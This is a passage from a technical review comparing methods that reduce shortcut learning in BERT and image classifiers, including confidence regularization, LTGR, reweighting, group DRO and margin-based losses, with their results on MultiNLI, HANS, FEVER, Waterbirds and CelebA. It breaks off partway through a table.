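Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so this is the same as training on the single target $0.2\,y + 0.8\,s$. The table shows both methods' targets for the same teacher output:

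| Shortcut degree $b$ | Confidence regularization | LTGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.21, 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.24, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.27, 0.27 |

If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 on each of the three running example pairs, confidence regularization lowers the target for that label to 0.43 on pair A, 0.87 on pair B and 0.95 on pair C.

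Raising the probabilities to the power $1-b$ has the same effect as multiplying the teacher's logits by $1-b$. At $b = 0.8$, the gaps between the logits shrink to a fifth of their original size. The labels keep their order at any $b$ below 1, so a student that matched every target would choose the same labels as the teacher on the training set.

The targets also retain the teacher's mistakes, because in confidence regularization the true label affects the target only through $b$. If the teacher wrongly assigns contradiction a probability of 0.90 for pair C, the low shortcut degree of 0.05 reduces it only to 0.89 in the target. Mixing in the true label as LTGR does would still leave contradiction at 0.71 and the correct label at about 0.25. How much this matters depends on how many counter-shortcut examples the teacher still gets wrong after training.

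### A push in both directions

The gradient on a logit is now $p_i - s_i$, or $p_i$ minus the mixed target in LTGR. Here is the gradient on the correct logit for pair A ($b = 0.90$), at the start of training and after the model has become confident:

| Method | Model at 0.33 | Model at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −0.67 | −0.03 |
| Weight 1 − b | −0.07 | −0.003 |
| Product of experts | −0.10 | −0.002 |
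| Confidence regularization | −0.09 | +0.54 |
| LTGR's loss | −0.21 | +0.43 |

Utama and colleagues say that product of experts gives a model too little incentive to learn from shortcut examples, and that confidence regularization restores that incentive. The first column doesn't support this, because the initial push on pair A is about as weak in both methods. The methods differ in the second column, where softening gives the model a definite stopping point at which "contradiction" is still the most likely label.

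In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 pairs with a negation word are contradictions. A network that receives only the negation word learns to predict the average target, about 0.39 for contradiction and 0.31 for each of the other labels, so it only slightly favors contradiction. The same network gave contradiction a probability of 0.49 under the weight $1-b$ and 0.33 under product of experts.

The method has a weak point when the student reads both sentences, because the gradient doesn't depend on how the student became confident. Training pushes a confidence of 0.97 on pair A down just as strongly whether the student compared the sentences properly or relied on "not". Meanwhile, the target of 0.87 on pair B encourages confidence that comes from comparing the sentences properly. One way for the student to fit both targets is to lower its confidence whenever "not" appears, so it would still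 be using the word.

Utama and colleagues justify the softened targets as better information about how likely each label is, given the shortcut features. That is hard to reconcile with pair A, where the share of contradictions among examples with "not" is 0.90 but the target is 0.43. The target describes data in which "not" predicts contradiction much less strongly than it does in the training set.

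Soft targets don't have to reduce accuracy. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on the spread of human annotators' answers were at least as accurate as models trained on single labels. They also matched the spread of answers better, with 32% lower divergence on average over three datasets. But those targets are soft where people disagree about the answer, and few people would disagree about pair A.

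### Confidence regularization on MultiNLI

Utama and colleagues compared their method with product of experts and learned-mixin, using the same bias-only model for all three. They trained BERT five times with each method. With a bias-only model built on overlap features, the average accuracies were:

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS: plain overlap | HANS: continuous part | HANS: grammatical unit |
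|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 57.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.0 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.3 | 69.6 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

The standard deviation between runs on HANS was 1.2 points for confidence regularization and 1.1 for standard training, so the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Product of experts gained just as much but had a higher standard deviation (2.6 points) and lost 1.5 points on MultiNLI.

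Almost all of the gain on HANS comes from two of its three kinds of items, those in which the hypothesis is a continuous part or a grammatical unit of the premise. On plain overlap items, where the words appear in a different order, confidence regularization gained 0.9 points and product of experts gained 0.5. These small gains are little evidence that either method improved how BERT handles word order.

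Confidence regularization compares less favorably with product of experts on MNLI-hard. With a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, confidence regularization raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.3% on the hard part of the test set with familiar genres, and from 75.9% to 77.3% on the hard part of the test set with new genres. Product of experts reached 79.8% and 78.7%, about twice the gain, but its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 83.5% compared with 84.6% for confidence regularization.

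The difference in cost is larger with the shallow model's scores. The three losses that Utama and colleagues combined with them did about equally well on HANS, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.4% with the weight $1-b$, to 80.7% with product of experts and only to 83.9% with confidence regularization. The scores were the same each time, so the loss must account for the difference. (Confidence regularization isn't always this cheap, and on Quora questions it did lose ordinary accuracy.)

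Softening the labels also made BERT's probabilities more accurate on ordinary data. On MultiNLI genres seen in training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points, while product of experts left it at 7.7 and learned-mixin raised it to 9.9. This measure ignores the direction of the gap, so some of the remaining 5.4 points may be confidence that is now too low. On HANS items where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise but doesn't follow from it, the model trained on softened labels was less sure of its answers than standard BERT, and more likely to be right when it was confident.

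### LTGR on MultiNLI

Du and colleagues ran their own versions of the competing methods, because their model has an extra recurrent layer (an LSTM) between BERT and the output. They also tested DistilBERT, a smaller network distilled from BERT. Besides reweighting and product of experts, they included a method that changes only the order of the training examples, starting with those the bias-only model finds easiest. The accuracies are averages over three runs:

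| Network and test set | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Changed order | LTGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: MultiNLI | 84.20 | 83.54 | 82.19 | 81.03 | 84.39 |
| BERT: hard | 75.38 | 76.83 | 77.08 | 76.97 | 77.12 |
| BERT: HANS | 52.17 | 57.30 | 58.57 | 56.39 | 58.03 |
| DistilBERT: MultiNLI | 82.37 | 80.52 | 80.17 | 80.37 | 83.16 |
| DistilBERT: hard | 72.95 | 73.27 | 74.37 | 74.10 | 73.63 |
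| DistilBERT: HANS | 53.83 | 55.63 | 52.21 | 54.62 | 55.88 |

On the hard set, the four methods applied to BERT score within 0.3 points of each other. With roughly 4,500 pairs in the set, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Simply sorting the training examples did as well as LTGR on this set. LTGR raised ordinary accuracy slightly with BERT and by 0.8 points with DistilBERT, while every other method lowered it on both networks.

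LTGR raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from a very low baseline of 52.17%, barely above the 50% a model gets by following the overlap rule, to 58.03%. That is still below the 61.1% that Utama and colleagues report for BERT with no remedy. Du and colleagues suspect that the recurrent layer in their model makes shortcut learning worse. If so, part of LTGR's gain comes from offsetting a problem that their own architecture introduced.

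Du and colleagues also varied $\alpha$, the share of the loss that comes from the softened target. Accuracy on the hard set rose as $\alpha$ increased, but 0.9 was too high. At that value, the target for an example with $b = 1$ is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which they consider too strong a penalty. If they used these results to choose 0.8, the reported score on the hard set is slightly inflated.

Confidence regularization corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and it kept its accuracy on MultiNLI. The difference in shortcut scores probably explains the contrast with LTGR. LTGR's word statistics alone give 51.3% of MultiNLI examples a shortcut degree of at least 0.5, while the overlap model of Utama and colleagues gave only 12% a score above 0.8. Because LTGR softens so much of the training set, it needs the true labels to keep enough signal.

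### FEVER, where simple weights do as well

Both groups also trained BERT on FEVER and tested it on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric:

| Method | Utama and colleagues: FEVER | Version 1 | Version 2 | Du and colleagues: FEVER | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 62.4 |
| Reweighting | 85.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 84.3 | 56.4 | 64.9 |
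| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 | 82.4 | 58.1 | 64.3 |
| Softened targets | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 85.5 | 57.9 | 65.0 |

Utama and colleagues found that reweighting by phrase counts beat confidence regularization on both versions, by 1.2 and 0.3 points, whereas Du and colleagues found that LTGR beat reweighting by 1.5 and 0.1 points. With only about 700 test pairs, none of these differences means much. Softening has a more consistent advantage on ordinary FEVER data, where it beat reweighting by about a point in both studies and product of experts by about three. The older weights from phrase counts are still hard to beat for robustness, and they reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points.

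### A planted quotation mark

Du and colleagues tested LTGR on a shortcut they controlled. They put a straight double quotation mark, which is otherwise rare in MultiNLI, before the hypothesis in a tenth of the entailed training pairs (about 13,000 pairs). They then tested DistilBERT on the hard set with the mark added to every hypothesis.

| Method | Ordinary MultiNLI | Marked entailments | Marked contradictions | Marked neutral pairs |
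|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.96 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LTGR | 82.10 | 98.63 | 30.45 | 17.53 |

After standard training, the model based every answer on the mark. LTGR reduced this reliance, but the model still got about 70% of the contradictions and 82% of the neutral pairs wrong.

This is a hard test because the training set contains almost no examples in which the mark appears with another label, so a model has little evidence that the mark is misleading. LTGR can still weaken the mark's influence by lowering the targets. At $b = 1$, the target of 0.47 for entailment and 0.27 for each other label requires a gap of only 0.56 between the logits, compared with about 5.3 for a confidence of 0.99. Other evidence in the sentences can overcome the smaller gap more easily. However, entailment is still the most likely label in the target, so a student can fit these examples perfectly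 using only the mark.

Du and colleagues don't report results on this test for reweighting, product of experts, or LTGR with shuffled scores. Their result shows that softening can weaken a planted shortcut, but not that it does so better than the alternatives. They also acknowledge that the student still relies heavily on shortcut words in some examples.

### How much of the gain comes from the score

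Distillation changes a model's behavior even when the targets aren't adjusted for shortcuts. To measure this effect, Utama and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's unflattened probabilities. It scored 64.4% on HANS, so self-distillation alone accounted for 3.3 of the 8 points gained. Flattening the targets according to the score accounted for the other 4.7 points.

They also trained with hard labels and no distillation, weighting each example by its softened probability for the correct label. Pair A would have a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.10 under the weight $1-b$, while pair C would have 0.95 under both. This gained 4.2 points on HANS, and MultiNLI accuracy was 84.7%, slightly above standard training. The gains from the two partial methods add up to 7.5 points, close to the full method's 8 points. Much of confidence regularization's effect on HANS may therefore come from ordinary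 reweighting with mild weights.

Neither experiment separates flattening in general from flattening the right examples. Du and colleagues did this by shuffling LTGR's scores among the training examples, so that the overall amount of softening stayed the same:

| Training of BERT | MultiNLI | Hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| LTGR, shuffled scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
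| LTGR, word statistics only | 84.28 | 76.56 | 57.12 |
| LTGR, early learning only | 84.35 | 76.51 | 56.39 |
| LTGR, full score | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

On HANS, shuffled scores still produced 3.1 points of the 5.9-point gain. The remaining 2.8 points, slightly less than half, can be attributed to matching each score to its own example. This share is uncertain, because if HANS results vary between runs as much as they did for Utama and colleagues, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.9 to 2.1 points.

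The effect is clearer on the hard set, where shuffled scores lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and correct scores raised it by 1.7. Assigning the scores to the right examples therefore improved accuracy by 3.5 points. Shuffling probably lowered accuracy because it also softens the labels of counter-shortcut examples, which teach a model not to trust the cue. It is less obvious why training with shuffled scores helps on HANS. Perhaps, when a model labels nearly everything in HANS as entailment, almost anything that makes it less certain will improve its accuracy.

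About half of the HANS gain, perhaps slightly more, depends on the score, as does all of the MNLI-hard gain. Nobody has run the shuffled control for confidence regularization in these studies, so the 59% figure is probably too high, because it includes whatever effect flattening the labels of random examples would have.

### Four later variants

Later methods keep the idea of limiting confidence but change how they do it. He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, add an extra class to the label, a method they call SoftLE. Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, adjust the distillation temperature for each example. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, do without a score and add a calibration term to the teacher's loss. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, train BERT to give similar answers with and without the shortcut words.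 The table shows accuracy for standard training and for the new method:

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftLE | 84.5 → 81.2 | 62.4 → 68.1 | 85.6 → 87.5 | 62.2 → 66.9 |
| HuaSLIM | 84.2 → 84.7 | 61.5 → 70.1 | 85.2 → 85.6 | 63.1 → 66.4 |
| MiMu | 84.2 → 83.2 | 61.5 → 70.7 | not tested | not tested |
| DBR | 84.5 → 84.5 | 62.4 → 68.6 | 85.6 → 86.4 | 63.1 → 66.4 |

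Several baseline scores are identical across papers. For example, the SoftLE and DBR papers list the same scores for standard BERT on MultiNLI, HANS and FEVER that Ghaddar and colleagues reported in 2021. If the later papers copied these scores, their reported gains also reflect any differences in training setup.

**SoftLE.** If the teacher's confidence $c$ on an example is above about 0.9, SoftLE calculates a shortcut degree

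$$s = \log_{1.48}(c + 0.2)$$

At a confidence of 0.99, the correct label gets a target of 0.56, an extra fourth class gets 0.44, and the two wrong labels stay at 0. The extra class exists only during training, so at test time the model chooses among the three real labels.

This looks like softening, but the loss can be split into two parts. Let $d$ be the probability of the extra class and $r_y = p_y/(1-d)$ the probability of the correct label among the real ones. Then

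$$L = -(1-s)\log r_y \;-\; \big[(1-s)\log(1-d) + s\log d\big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss with a weight of $1-s$. The second trains the model to predict the shortcut degree. Among the real labels, the correct one still has a target of 1, so the loss never reduces its share of the probability given to those labels. SoftLE therefore reweights examples and adds a prediction task, and its drop of 3.3 points on MultiNLI is similar to the drop from reweighting with a weak model's scores.

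The score also hardly separates shortcut examples from the rest, because the teacher was more than 90% confident on over nine tenths of ordinary FEVER examples and about eight tenths of out-of-distribution ones. On FEVER, the timing of softening mattered too. Accuracy on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric was 66.9% when the first two epochs used ordinary labels, compared with 63.9% when labels were softened throughout. He and colleagues see this as consistent with early shortcut learning, though one might have expected softening to help most at that stage. The 3-point difference, measured on 712 pairs, may be due to chance.

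**HuaSLIM.** Distillation often divides the teacher's logits by a constant temperature $T$ to flatten its probabilities. HuaSLIM divides them by $T + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the example's shortcut degree. If $T$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the temperature is 2, which gives the same target as $b = 0.5$ in confidence regularization. To calculate $\beta$, Ren and Xiong look for words that are strongly tied to a label when weighted by BERT's attention, but less so when weighted by human attention. A program called EZ-Reader simulates the human attention by estimating how long a person would look at each word.

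With a constant temperature, the method scored 64.2% on HANS instead of 70.1%, so 5.9 points of its 8.6-point gain depend on $\beta$, as do 2.6 of the 3.3 points on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric. These shares are higher than LTGR's, but again the control doesn't match the overall amount of softening. HuaSLIM also trains the student to copy the simulated human attention. Without this, HANS accuracy was 68.9% and MultiNLI accuracy 84.3%, so copying seems to contribute most of the small in-distribution gain. Robustness depends more on comparing the two kinds of attention. When Ren and Xiong scored words only by how strongly they were tied to a label, HANS accuracy was 66.3%.

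In MiMu, Zhao and colleagues add the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label to the teacher's cross-entropy. Like cross-entropy, this term is lowest when the correct label has a probability of 1, so it sets no limit on confidence for an example the model already gets right. If the correct label of pair A has a probability of 0.97, the term pushes it slightly higher, although Zhao and colleagues describe the method as self-calibration that prevents overconfidence.

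More of the effect seems to come from the student, which learns from the teacher's outputs while MiMu randomly hides about 20% of the positions in its attention. The student must also keep the rest of its attention close to the teacher's. On HANS, the teacher alone scored 65.5%, and the student scored 68.8% without the squared term and 70.7% with it. On photographs with misleading watermarks added, however, the teacher alone scored 80.7%, slightly above the full method's 80.4% and well above the 73.6% of standard training.

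MiMu's effect on in-distribution accuracy depends on the test set. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MultiNLI genres absent from the training data and fell by 1.0 point on the genres that match it, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that MiMu does no harm. They trained MiMu for 20 epochs, while their figures for standard BERT are identical to Ren and Xiong's and may come from much shorter training.

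**DBR.** This method sets no target for confidence. It uses integrated gradients to find the three words in each example that a standard BERT relies on most, and sometimes hides them. The main model makes one prediction for the original and one for the masked version, and the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}})$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 when the two predictions are the same and grows as they differ more. On MultiNLI, $\lambda$ is 1.5. Suppose that with "not" and two other words hidden in pair A, the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.40 and splits the rest equally between the other two labels. If that prediction stayed fixed, the loss would be lowest when the model gave contradiction a probability of about 0.89 on the original pair. A model that answers correctly without the hidden words can stay fully confident.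 This addresses the weakness of softened targets, which penalize confidence on pair A however the model arrived at it.

The three words may matter for the answer, so Li and colleagues hide them only with a probability equal to the shortcut degree. Always hiding them lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.9% on MultiNLI, from 68.6% to 67.4% on HANS, and from 59.2% to 55.1% on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, where it removed the whole gain.

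The shortcut degree is questionable. It measures how confident a small network is when given only the three words, but this network classified 97% of MultiNLI examples correctly. Three words from a sentence pair should not be that informative, since a classifier given the whole hypothesis gets only about 54% right. The network receives BERT's encodings of the three words, which also reflect the words around them. It was also tested on examples from the training set, whose labels BERT had probably already learned. The shortcut degree may therefore reflect BERT's confidence in an example more than how informative the three words are.

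## Confidence limits on every example, and training until all examples fit

An ordinary label always pushes confidence higher, so a network large enough to fit its whole training set can keep growing more confident for as long as training lasts. This long period of training after every example fits limits what example weights can achieve. It also motivates methods that limit confidence on all examples in the same way, without using a shortcut degree.

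### Where long training leads

The clearest results are for linear classifiers with two labels. Such a classifier outputs a single number $f(x)$, a weighted sum of the input features, and predicts the label from its sign. If the correct label $y$ is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the margin $m = y f(x)$ is the correct label's logit minus the other label's. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

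Training data are separable if some set of coefficients gives every example a positive margin. Doubling those coefficients doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent still settles on a direction. After $t$ steps the coefficients are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

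where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest coefficients that give every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason is that an example with a large margin pulls on the coefficients with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. One with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10, so the examples with the smallest margins end up determining the direction. This takes a very long time. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$.

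### Why example weights fade

Giving an example a weight $v$ multiplies its pull by $v$, which has the same effect as shifting its margin by a constant:

$$v\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln v)}$$

The weight $1 - b_y$ is 0.10 for pair A and 0.95 for pair C. This ratio of 9.5 is equivalent to shifting the margin by $\ln 9.5 \approx 2.25$, which matters a lot when margins are around 3 but very little when they are around 100. Any positive weights therefore lead to the same maximum-margin direction, although doubling the margins from their level at step 1,000 takes roughly a million steps.

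A product of experts with a fixed bias-only model also adds a constant to the margin. With two labels, the constant is $\ln\frac{b_y}{1-b_y}$, which is 2.2 when the bias-only probability $b_y$ is 0.9. It too becomes negligible as the margins grow.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the fading in real networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that effect had disappeared for most of the weights. With a majority vote taken over nine runs for each weighting, the differently weighted networks agreed on 82% of labels, while networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. Flipping 5% of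 the training labels did not change the result, because the network could fit those too.

They saw the same fading with BERT on a paraphrase task, but the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. So the fading is probably not much of a problem for the weighted BERT models that did well on HANS, and their gains may even have depended on stopping so soon.

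Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, which includes group DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more features than examples. Whatever the weights, every update is a combination of the training inputs, so the model can only move within the space those inputs span. Exactly one solution in that space fits every example. They checked this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, reweighting and group DRO all ended at the same coefficients.

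For classification, they proved that a linear model converges to the maximum-margin solution if the weights converge to positive values. They also have results for very wide networks, but the one for classification requires regularization because the approximation used in the proof fails when the parameters grow without limit. These results don't cover networks that stop training early.

A weight of exactly zero is different because it removes the example, and this can change which examples have the smallest margins. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that subsampling a class had a lasting effect where weighting didn't. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) likewise found that subsampling the majority group worked in networks that fit all their training data, while giving the minority more weight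 failed.

Changing the tail of the loss can also preserve the effect of example weights. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that the maximum-margin result does not hold if the loss falls only as a power of the margin. A weight $v$ then rescales the margin $m$ instead of shifting it, because $v\,m^{-\alpha} = (m / v^{1/\alpha})^{-\alpha}$, and its effect doesn't fade. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses of this kind and finds that weighting is more effective with them, even in models with more parameters than examples.

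### What early stopping and strong regularization restore

If weights fade because the model fits everything, one remedy is to prevent it from fitting everything. In the study that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and Hashimoto, with Koh and Liang, tried early stopping and an L2 penalty (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. The table gives average / worst-group test accuracy:

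| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, all examples fit | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, all examples fit | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Standard training, strong L2 | 95.7 / 21.3 | 95.8 / 37.8 | no improvement |
| Group DRO, strong L2 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.5 / 86.7 | no improvement |
| Standard training, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
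| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference at all until something kept the network from fitting every example. It then more than doubled worst-group accuracy, at a cost of one to three points of average accuracy. (On Waterbirds it helped by 17 points even when the network fit everything, so the fading isn't always complete.)

Regularization without example weights lowered accuracy on rare examples. A network that can't fit every example must get some wrong, and under standard training those are the rare ones. With strong L2 regularization on Waterbirds, the network classified only 35.7% of the smallest group correctly, even in the training set.

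Combining reweighting with an L2 penalty is awkward because the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, an otherwise unrelated setting. Byrd and Lipton question how to choose a penalty that gives the right weighting effect. Dropout didn't restore the effect in their experiments, presumably because it doesn't penalize large parameters. The regularization also has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues proved for wide networks with squared error that if a regularized, reweighted model can still bring its training error below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of standard training by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

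Weights can also fail for other reasons. With early stopping and a tuned L2 penalty, sampling all groups equally often raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%, but on MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, below the 66.4% of standard training. Sagawa and Hashimoto think equal sampling overemphasized the rarest MultiNLI group at the expense of the others.

### Limits that are the same for every example

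A soft target lets the loss reach its minimum at a finite margin. With two labels and a target of 0.9, the gradient is zero at a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. With a hard label, the gradient isn't zero at any finite margin. Multiplying the loss by a positive weight affects how fast the model trains but doesn't change either result.

Limiting confidence on every example requires no knowledge of the shortcut. The oldest method is label smoothing, which takes a share $\epsilon$ of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ labels, leaving the correct one with $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/K$. An entropy penalty favours spread-out predictions by using the loss $-\log p_y - \beta H(p)$. (Clark and colleagues' entropy penalty has a different purpose, since it acts on the bias-only model's scaled probabilities.) Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1 -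 p_y)^\gamma$, and the squared-logit penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$ to the loss.

For a single two-label example, the push toward the correct label ends here:

| Loss | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with any positive weight | none | none |
| Focal loss with any $\gamma$ | none | none |
| Label smoothing, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.2 | 0.90 |
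| Squared-logit penalty, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 2.1 | 0.89 |

Unlike the other methods, focal loss shrinks the gradient on the correct logit without ever changing its sign. At $\gamma = 2$ and a confidence of 0.9, the gradient is about −0.003, compared with −0.1 for cross-entropy. The loss still has an exponential tail, so in the linear case it leads to the same maximum-margin direction as cross-entropy.

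Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) tested focal loss on natural language inference in *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose and in-distribution accuracy fell slightly, but focal loss did worse than methods that weight examples using a separate estimate of the shortcut. This is to be expected, since the model's own confidence doesn't show which pairs it solved with a shortcut.

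There is little evidence on how label smoothing and the entropy penalty affect reliance on shortcuts. The closest test in natural language inference is a control in which Du and colleagues shuffled LTGR's scores, so that the amount of softening no longer depended on the shortcut. This helped on HANS but hurt on MNLI-hard. Unlike label smoothing, the control still softened some examples more than others, but its results give little reason to expect much benefit from label smoothing.

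### How a shortcut beats a perfect feature

The two remaining methods come with a theory of why limiting confidence should help. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and most of the other early work, a model uses the shortcut because the shortcut carries extra information about the label. But in Waterbirds the bird alone determines the label, so a model could reach zero loss while ignoring the background. This leaves the question of why models still use the background.

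Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a small linear task. One feature equals the label exactly. A second feature, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and is ten times as large. The other 298 features are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got less than 40% right.

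This happens because, among classifiers that fit every training example, $\hat w$ has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Using the perfect feature alone takes a coefficient of 1, for a sum of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a coefficient of only 0.1, for a sum of 0.01. The shortcut alone misclassifies the counter-shortcut examples, but the classifier can memorize them, because with many noise features each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. Memorizing $k$ examples with $d$ noise features adds about $4k/d$ to the sum. With 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise features, the total is about 0.014, or somewhat more if the patterns overlap by chance. This is far smaller than the sum for the perfect feature, so long training favors the shortcut plus memorized exceptions.

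An ordinary L2 penalty doesn't help here, because it too favors small coefficients. At best it brought test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse.

Equal margins do help keep a model from relying on the shortcut. If the perfect feature contributes $a$ to the margin and the shortcut contributes $u$, the margin is $a + u$ on shortcut examples and $a - u$ on counter-shortcut examples, plus whatever the noise features add. Puli and colleagues proved that when there are more examples than features, the noise features can't offset this difference, so all margins can be equal only if $u = 0$.

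By the same algebra, softening shortcut examples more than others can make a classifier learn the shortcut in reverse. Suppose the target is 0.60 on shortcut examples and 0.95 on the rest, which means margins of 0.41 and 2.94. A classifier that fits both has $a = 1.67$ and $u = -1.27$, and the negative $u$ means the shortcut is reversed. The classifier still gets every example right, because both margins are positive. But in this setting, an equal limit works better than one that varies with the shortcut degree.

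The older explanation is gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that once a network has learned one strong feature, it already classifies the examples containing that feature correctly, so those examples produce almost no gradient and leave too little signal for learning anything else. They proved that in a linearized network with two weakly coupled features, strengthening one reduces what the network learns about the other. Replacing the usual L2 penalty with the squared-logit penalty removed the coupling.

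Puli and colleagues object that the proof assumes nearly unrelated training examples. In their linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut value are very similar, yet the squared-logit penalty still works. The two groups therefore agree on the remedy but disagree about why it works. Equal margins seem to explain the linear task better, though neither proof applies directly to a network with many more parameters than examples. Such a network can reach equal margins in many ways, some of which use the shortcut.

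### What the squared-logit penalty and margin control achieved

Pezeshki and colleagues report worst-group and average accuracy on CelebA over ten runs. The squared-logit penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy and 91.8% average accuracy.

The gain looks less impressive next to the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned standard training. This experiment also replaced the simple penalty with $\frac{\lambda}{2}(f(x) - \gamma)^2$, using separate values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for each class. This gave four settings to tune, so some of the benefit may come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair.

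The second test used Colored MNIST, in which the color of a handwritten digit agrees with its label 80–90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no model that uses only shape can exceed 75%. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, while training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. Part of this fall comes from no longer memorizing wrong labels, but a rule that used only color would get about 85%, so the method also loses accuracy on data with the usual colors. The settings for every method in this comparison were tuned on the test environment.

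The network had still learned the color. When the researchers removed the shapes and left only the reversed colors, it got 9.4% right, the same as the standard network. But its predictions on these images were much less confident, so when a shape was present, the shape could override the color.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have no planted shortcut, the penalty cost no ordinary accuracy (92.8% to 92.9% and 69.2% to 70.5%).

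Puli and colleagues call their own family of losses margin control. Each one falls until the margin reaches a chosen value and then rises. The simplest, $\sigma$-stitch, is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin of $u$ and its mirror image beyond it:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \log(1 + e^{-m}) & m \le u \\ \log(1 + e^{-(2u - m)}) & m > u \end{cases}$$

Another, $\sigma$-damp, replaces the margin in the loss with $m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. That expression peaks at $m = 1.278\,T$. The main text mistakenly gives the peak's height, $0.278\,T$, as its position. A third adds $\lambda \log(1 + f(x)^2)$ to the loss, and the squared-logit penalty also belongs to the family.

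The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The first number is for settings chosen with group labels in the validation data, the second for settings chosen without them:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 / 69.1 | 72.8 / 57.5 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
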